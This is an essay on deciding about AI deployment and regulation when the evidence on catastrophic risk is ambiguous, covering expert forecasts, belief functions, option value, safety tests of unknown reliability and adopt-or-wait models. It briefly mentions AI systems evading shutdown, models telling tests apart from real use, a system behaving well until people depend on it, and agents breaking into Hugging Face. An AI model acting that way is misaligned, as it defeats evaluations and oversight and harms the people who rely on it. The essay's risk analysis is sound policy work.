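Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland consulted 272 experts, who gave a much higher figure. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports it as a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI will gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause harm that could kill millions. Part of the difference must come from the definitions, since the other panel's threshold is over 800 million deaths. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says the 272 experts rated each risk over three rounds in late 2025, revising their answers after seeing their peers' reasoning.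 This procedure can spread good arguments, but it can also bring answers together without any new evidence, as in DeGroot's model of people who average their opinions.

IDM adds that many risk frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. One group's estimate is twice that limit, and the panel's is at most a tenth of it. A regulator's decision could therefore depend on which experts she consulted and how she defined catastrophe.

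### Missing evidence, or different ways of reading it

The gap may persist because the decisive evidence hasn't arrived. Many skeptics in the 2023 project found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their estimates. The changes they expected were bound to be small, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently see more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%. The groups' forecasts were also closer over longer periods. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction and a halving of the population, over the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. For the period before 2100, the figures were 35% and 7.6%. If people disagree mainly about timing, they will learn who was right as the years pass.

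Alternatively, people may disagree about how to read the evidence. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to start from the many species that died out after humans arrived. Even if evaluators found that AI could replicate itself and evade shutdown, the median skeptic's estimate would rise only to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would be 25%. If economic growth exceeded 15%, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their estimates. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign of danger to come.

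If someone adopted all 22 views as her set of priors, the set would meet one of the requirements for dilation, because either answer would raise some of her probabilities and lower others. The answer might not narrow her range.

Both explanations seem partly right. Evidence about speed has been arriving, and superforecasters have moved toward the experts on impact and timelines. But in 2023 the skeptics and the concerned already gave similar probabilities, 90% and 88%, that AI would surpass humans at most economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. Their estimates of catastrophe still differed by a factor of more than 100, so faster progress alone is unlikely to bring them together. They would also need evidence about what such systems do and how well people control them. Some disagreements may be about moral premises or definitions instead of evidence. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper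 on podcast debates about AI, separates both from factual and causal premises.

### Whether to give a probability at all

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these numbers. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and scientists can use physics and records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk of large ones. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable record and no reliable model, so forecasters have to guess.

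A track record also can't show who guesses well. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never reports less than 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the other would score better. They also suspect that estimates run high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to go into AI research. They object only to using the estimates in public policy, where a government has to justify restrictions to the people who bear them.

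This is a strong case against relying on any single figure, but it counts against 0.1% as much as against 25%. A maxmin decision maker could accept all of it and conclude that her range of probabilities should be wide, which would make her more cautious. But as Narayanan and Kapoor argue with the example of an alien invasion, if she admits every probability that nobody has refuted, she will have to guard against everything.

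In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts for more than one number. In Dempster and Shafer's theory of evidence, belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Her belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, and its plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might all have stars. If she had to give a single probability, she might say 1/3, because one of the three sides she has seen has a star.

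Lohn shows that the skeptics and the concerned group could have the same belief in catastrophe even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 250.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

The probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by all the evidence, for and against. In this illustration, the groups disagree only about how much evidence there is against catastrophe. Nobody asked the participants for these figures, and Lohn thinks the concerned group probably did see stronger evidence for catastrophe. But asking would at least show whether the groups disagree about the evidence for catastrophe, the evidence against it, or both.

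The method also has problems, some of which Lohn acknowledges. Experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities, and they have had less practice. The results depend on how an analyst interprets and combines the answers. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, belief and plausibility are both 4.2%.

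Lohn warns that plausibility isn't always an upper limit on probability. A maxmin decision maker who used it as one anyway, with the earlier precaution threshold of 15%, would hold back under either group's figures in the table. To change her decision, researchers would have to raise the evidence against catastrophe to at least 85%. Finding no evidence of danger would help only if the search had a low enough miss rate.

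## Waiting to learn before deploying AI

A developer who can't yet show that a system is safe may prefer to wait. Waiting can make sense even for someone who would deploy today if she had to choose between now and never. She may be unable to undo a deployment, but if she holds the system back now, she can still deploy it next year. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value". In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that someone considering an irreversible project, such as developing a wild area, will be too quick to go ahead if she weighs its expected benefits and costs without counting what she could learn by waiting.

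Take a developer with a single prior who gives a system a 10% probability of being dangerous. As before, deploying a safe system brings a gain of 1 and deploying a dangerous one a loss of 17/3. Suppose that waiting a year costs 10%, so that every later gain or loss counts for 0.9 of its size. Deploying now is worth 0.33. If she waits a year and learns nothing, deploying is worth 0.30. But suppose she can use the year to run a test that clears 95% of safe systems and 50% of dangerous ones. If she deploys only after a pass, waiting is worth

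0.9 × (0.90 × 0.95 − 0.10 × 0.50 × 17/3) = 0.51.

The option value is 0.51 − 0.30 = 0.21, much more than the 0.03 she loses from the delay itself. This value depends on both irreversibility and learning. If she could withdraw a dangerous system before it did any harm, she would do better to deploy at once, and if she learned nothing during the year, waiting would have no benefit.

As Good's proof implies, option value is never negative for someone with a single prior. A maxmin decision maker doesn't have this assurance.

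### When a safety test is worth the wait

In the constructed example of a safety test, the developer's probability of danger ranged from 5% to 20%, a safe system passed 95% of the time, and the miss rate was ambiguous. Deploying now has a worst-case value of 1 − 0.20 × 20/3 = −0.33. If M is the highest possible miss rate, waiting for the test and deploying after a pass has a worst-case value of

0.9 × (0.80 × 0.95 − 0.20 × M × 17/3).

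This is 0.17 if M is 50% and −0.34 if M is 100%. Holding back is worth 0, so a maxmin developer waits for the first test but holds back if she has only the second. Waiting and holding back are equally good when M is about 67%, the same limit that decided whether a pass could justify release. Delay doesn't affect this limit because it shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

The 15% precaution threshold comes from comparing deploying with never deploying. If she can test first, deploying now also has to be better than testing, so the threshold for immediate deployment may be much lower. The table shows her best choice for different upper probabilities of danger before the test.

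| Highest possible miss rate | Deploy now | Test, then deploy after a pass | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Up to 4.4% | 4.4%–25.1% | Above 25.1% |
| 90% | Up to 11.9% | 11.9%–15.7% | Above 15.7% |
| 100% | Up to 15% | Never | Above 15% |

A good test therefore leads her to delay some systems she would otherwise have deployed at once, and lets her deploy some she would otherwise never have deployed. If the test might miss every dangerous system, her best choice is to decide without it.

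Dilation can make even a free and immediate test harmful. Suppose the priors range from 5% to 14.5% and the miss rate could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Deploying now is worth 0.03. The upper probability is 15.1% after a pass and far higher after a failure, so a developer who updates every prior would not deploy after either result. She would give up as much as 0.03 to avoid the test.

### How the updating rule changes the choice

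The next table uses the earlier range of 5% to 20% and compares the plan to deploy after a pass with what the developer would actually do after one.

| Highest possible miss rate | Worst-case value of the plan | Full Bayesian, after a pass | Maximum likelihood, after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17 | Deploy (upper probability 11.6%) | Deploy (2.7%) |
| 90% | −0.23 | Hold back (19.1%) | Deploy (4.7%) |
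| 100% | −0.34 | Hold back (20.8%) | Hold back (20.8%) |

Full Bayesian updating agrees with the plan in every row, because the same prior is worst before the test and after a pass.

Maximum likelihood updating gives a different result in the second row. Before the test, the developer would reject a plan to deploy after a pass, because its worst-case value is −0.23. Once the system passes, she deploys it anyway. If she foresaw this, she would refuse the test. Cheng's compromise with α at 0.7 also leads her to deploy, at an upper probability of 9.0%. Kovach's threshold with ρ at 0.8 leads to the same choices as full Bayesian updating. Two developers with the same payoffs, priors and test result can therefore disagree about deployment just because they update differently.

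### Learning as time passes

The value of waiting also depends on where the learning comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that it comes with time. In their model, a new technology could spread to every sector of the economy. It grows faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors using it can't switch back. The planner has a single prior and cares only about expected output net of damage. Each year without a disaster makes her more optimistic, however widely people use the technology.

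A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the current rate of disaster, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times what it would lose by being stuck. In the main example, the planner starts with a 20% probability that a disaster will ever happen. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, her probability falls to 8.4% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3.3% after 40.

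The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. A better technology spreads more slowly because its damage grows with its abilities. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. This second reason depends heavily on the discount rate, which is 4% in the example. People who need the benefits within the next decade would lose more from the delay.

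Suppose a set of priors puts the initial probability of disaster between 10% and 40%. After 20 quiet years, full Bayesian updating narrows the range to 4%–20%. But if a disaster could also take 200 years on average, the upper probability falls only to 38%, because 20 quiet years are then weak evidence. The range still doesn't dilate, because the absence of a disaster isn't evidence of danger under any of the priors.

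### Learning through use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) replaces this assumption and often reaches the opposite conclusion. In his model, which also uses a single prior, people discover harm only by using AI. The model has two periods, and if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

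If adoption is reversible, the ability to learn from it favors moving faster. When full adoption in the first period reveals for certain whether AI is harmful, society can stop in the second period if it is and continue if it isn't. With the payoffs used above, adoption is then worth (1 − p) × 1.9 − p × 17/3, where p is the probability of harm. This is positive as long as p is below about 25%. Without learning, the limit would be 15%.

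If adoption is irreversible, the ability to learn can lead the planner to adopt AI partially instead of fully or not at all. At a 10% probability of harm, learning reduces her adoption from 100% to 83%, so that she can still protect part of the economy. At 16%, it raises her adoption from zero to 46%, because the information justifies some risk.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
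|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, possibly faster for a pessimist |
| As time passes, or in a laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The table shows how being able to learn changes a planner's adoption in the first period, relative to a planner who can't learn. Gans argues that laboratory tests are least reliable where harm depends on how people respond. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change behavior once millions of people use it.

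This is a good argument for deploying systems whose harms would show up early and be small enough to correct. Gans has in mind harms such as misinformation, job losses and weaker cybersecurity. The argument doesn't apply to an irreversible catastrophe, or to a model whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't recall the copies. The argument also depends on harm becoming more visible as use grows. If a dangerous system behaved well until people depended on it, an early period without visible harm would be little evidence that it was safe.

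### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two sources of learning, so both scaling up a technology and waiting can produce information. A firm decides how far to scale up in each period and can never scale back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is, either because it captures more of the gains or because others bear more of the harm.

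The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly what it wants, so she looks for the policy with the best worst case. That policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may go in each period, which she sets based on what she knows at the time. The worst case is a firm that has no information she lacks. Her best option would then be to choose the path herself, and the cap holds the firm to that path. If a better-informed firm goes slower than the cap, society gains, because anything that worries an eager firm would worry the public more.

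If the technology has finitely many levels, the speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to replace later. But the regulator and the firm share one prior about whether the technology is good or bad, and the regulator considers the worst case only over what the firm learns and wants. A regulator with a set of priors about the danger itself could still want to abandon her plan, for the reasons that make maxmin dynamically inconsistent.

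Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be. In June 2026, they wrote that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a lot from scaling. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident shows how quickly a favorable record can change, though it doesn't prove that a pause in 2023 would have been right.

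### Safety research of unknown productivity

Waiting may make a system safer as well as reveal how safe it is. If a year of safety research halved the developer's range from 5%–20% to 2.5%–10%, deploying at the end of that year would have a worst-case value of 0.30, even without a test. If the research might achieve nothing, the top of her range would still be 20%.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies this problem for a regulator who wants to promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that development will fall no more than a year behind schedule. The deadline stands for a rival that might take the lead. The regulator doesn't know how much protection a month of safety research provides. She fixes her rule in advance, and it must satisfy both limits for every level of protection she can't rule out.

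The numbers are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization, not on measurements. At full speed, going from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the top human experts takes 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. The ceiling on risk is 4.9% a month for three leading companies combined. Without any protection, the risk from the final system would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve it about 5.8 times. Gan sets the standard research productivity so that a year's pause with ordinary safety research would reduce the 75% to 40%. At that productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even with all computing power devoted to safety, and the whole task takes 17.2 months. The schedule allows 30 months, the original 18 plus a year of delay. If productivity is below 57% of the standard value (17.2/30), no rule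 can both keep risk under the ceiling and finish on schedule.

In one policy that comes close to this limit, the company uses all its computing power for safety research for a year, then develops the system at the original pace. Because computing power has quadrupled during the year, development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This works if productivity is at least 69% of the standard value. At 69%, the policy leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, and they receive nothing for the first 30 months.

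Better evidence reduces the loss from the promise, but only if it rules out the pessimistic end of the range, as with the miss rate. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the standard value, the company could study safety for 7.5 months and customers would lose 4.1%.

The result also depends on whether early research still protects later systems. If half of the knowledge loses its value as systems improve, the policy needs research to be more productive than in the standard case. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can raise the risk, because the world spends longer with dangerous systems in use. In one of Gan's examples of this case, rules that reserve computing power for customers and safety add 5.4 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe.

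### Why these models don't show dilation

| Model | What waiting provides | How it treats uncertainty | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Information, as time passes | Single prior | Adopt slowly, then faster |
| Gans | Information only if people use AI | Single prior | Often adopt faster, especially if adoption is reversible |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Information from both time and use | Single prior, with a worst case over what the firm learns and wants | Set a speed limit that follows the evidence |
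| Gan | Safer systems | Worst case over research productivity, with no updating | Do safety research first, if it is productive enough |

The first three models can't show dilation because each uses a single prior, which has no range to widen. Gan's regulator has a range of priors but never revises it. These models are useful for working out how long to wait when the evidence will be informative, but not for deciding what to do when a test might leave the regulator less sure than before, which is the case that matters most if the miss rate is unknown.

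*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) considers the choice most similar to the one in the safety-test example. It proposes that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release an algorithm at once or must try it in a restricted setting, and then use the results to allow or withdraw it. The proposal fits any test with a known miss rate, but if the restricted trial might miss every dangerous system, the second decision is no easier than the first.

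### How much evidence to demand

Governments face the same problem, known as the "evidence dilemma". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe it as a choice between acting too early, which may entrench rules that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data, which may leave society exposed to serious harm. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Evidence from tests may also be getting worse, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

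"Waiting for evidence" can mean delaying either deployment or regulation. A developer who delays deployment is making the cautious choice, whereas a government that delays regulation lets deployment continue.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argued that policymakers should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. This applies an option-value argument to regulation, since a bad law can be as hard to undo as a bad deployment. The standard need not require that harm has already happened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modeling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, and also stresses acting early, while the opportunity exists.

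Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of proof favors inaction and that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and harms that have never happened leave no record. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. A vehicle with a one in ten chance of failing on each flight would complete nine flights safely 39% of the time. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also called for more research to delay regulation.

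Sets of priors make the disagreement more precise. Under a high standard of proof for regulation, a regulator restricts a system only if every prior supports doing so, which in the example requires a lower probability of at least 15%. A maxmin regulator restricts it unless the upper probability is at most 15%. With a range of 5% to 20%, the first rule allows deployment and the second forbids it, so the outcome depends on who has to produce the evidence. A test that dilates the range can't resolve the disagreement, because the range still includes 15% whatever the result.

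Casper and colleagues propose a way around this by separating rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone the first kind, such as a ban on certain uses. But they treat it as a reason to adopt the second kind sooner, because registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections all produce evidence. Critics worry about paperwork and a slide into heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that the burden is usually light, and that heavier rules would follow only if people found the new information persuasive.

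Their proposal also corrects a weakness of worst-case reasoning. Suppose a year-long study would reveal the test's exact miss rate, and the test itself would take another year. If the miss rate were 50%, the developer could deploy after a pass, and the whole plan would be worth at least 0.16. If it were 100%, she would hold back and get 0. The study's worst-case value is therefore 0, the same as never finding out, so a strict maxmin developer would pay nothing for it. Yet a free study is at least as good as no study under every prior, and better under many. Ellsberg's weighted rule would give her a reason to pay. If she follows maxmin instead, a government has a good reason to require or fund the study.

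### Rules fixed in advance

Many companies and governments try to decide in advance how they will respond to test results, using rules of the form "if tests show X, do Y". Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how the companies plan to manage risks as their models improve. Most such measures are voluntary.

A fixed rule can stop someone with a set of priors from dropping a good plan because a different prior has become the worst one. It also prevents her from choosing an updating method after she has seen the result, and it lets people who disagree about when a dangerous ability will appear agree now on what to do if it does.

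A rule about X is incomplete unless it covers the case in which nobody can tell whether X is true. According to Bengio and colleagues, this happened in 2025, when several companies found that their tests couldn't rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards.

The companies' choice was a defensible way to treat ambiguous evidence if they had good evidence about their safeguards. Suppose the developer's system has passed a test with a miss rate of up to 90%, so that its upper probability of danger is 19.1%, and safeguards would cost a tenth of the gain. If the safeguards also prevent half of the expected loss from a dangerous system, deploying has a worst-case value of 0.19, which is better than holding back. If they might prevent nothing, the worst case is −0.36. Deployment is justified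 only if the safeguards prevent at least a third of the loss. A developer that is unsure whether they would do so faces the original problem again, because the evidence about the safeguards is ambiguous too.

An adequate rule would state the highest miss rate that the evidence hasn't excluded, the method for updating, and what happens if the upper probability stays above the threshold. It would not count passing a test of unknown reliability as evidence of safety. It would also limit training against the test and have an expiry date, because the miss rate may rise with the next model.

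Whoever writes the rule also has to decide whether the dates or the level of risk will change if learning is slow. Gan compares rules that fix how companies divide their computing power, which set the dates and let the risk vary, with a ceiling on risk, which can move the dates. In the example, a ceiling that delays development by a year at the standard productivity delays it by 25 months at half that productivity and by 52 months at a quarter. A government that expects to give up after a year couldn't keep a promise to enforce such a ceiling.

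Fixed rules can also be too rigid. A new scenario may reveal a harm that the tests didn't cover, or a test may reject safe systems for a trivial reason. Some freedom to revise the rules is therefore necessary, but a company that can revise its own rule whenever the rule becomes inconvenient has not committed to it. It is safer to give the power to revise to someone who doesn't gain from deployment and to say beforehand what kind of evidence would justify a change.

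### What indefinite delay costs

The calculations so far have given holding back a value of 0, which favors delay. Bengio and colleagues note that people already use AI to good effect in health care, science and education. Delay may deprive some people of benefits they can never recover. A patient who dies before a treatment arrives gains nothing from later deployment, so delaying can be irreversible, just as deploying can.

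If holding back could lead to a loss of as much as 1/3, it would be no better than deploying now when the upper probability of danger is 20%. If the loss could be as much as 1/2, deploying now would be better, even though the danger is just as uncertain. A maxmin decision maker therefore needs a realistic range for the loss from waiting as well as for the risk of deployment.

The losses from delay also compound. If each round of testing reduces the remaining value of deployment by 10%, less than half is left after seven rounds. Waiting may still be worthwhile if each round brings better evidence. But if the test dilates the range and nobody is measuring its miss rate, another round can't change the decision. If the developer keeps testing anyway, she has in effect decided never to deploy, and she should compare that decision directly with deploying.

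If a less careful rival would deploy a system with an upper probability of danger of 30%, the worst case of holding back might be −1 instead of 0, and deploying first, with a worst case of −0.33, would look like the cautious choice. This argument is valid only if deploying first would stop the rival. If both companies would deploy, going first adds a second danger without removing the first, and an agreement that delayed both would be worth more than either company's head start.
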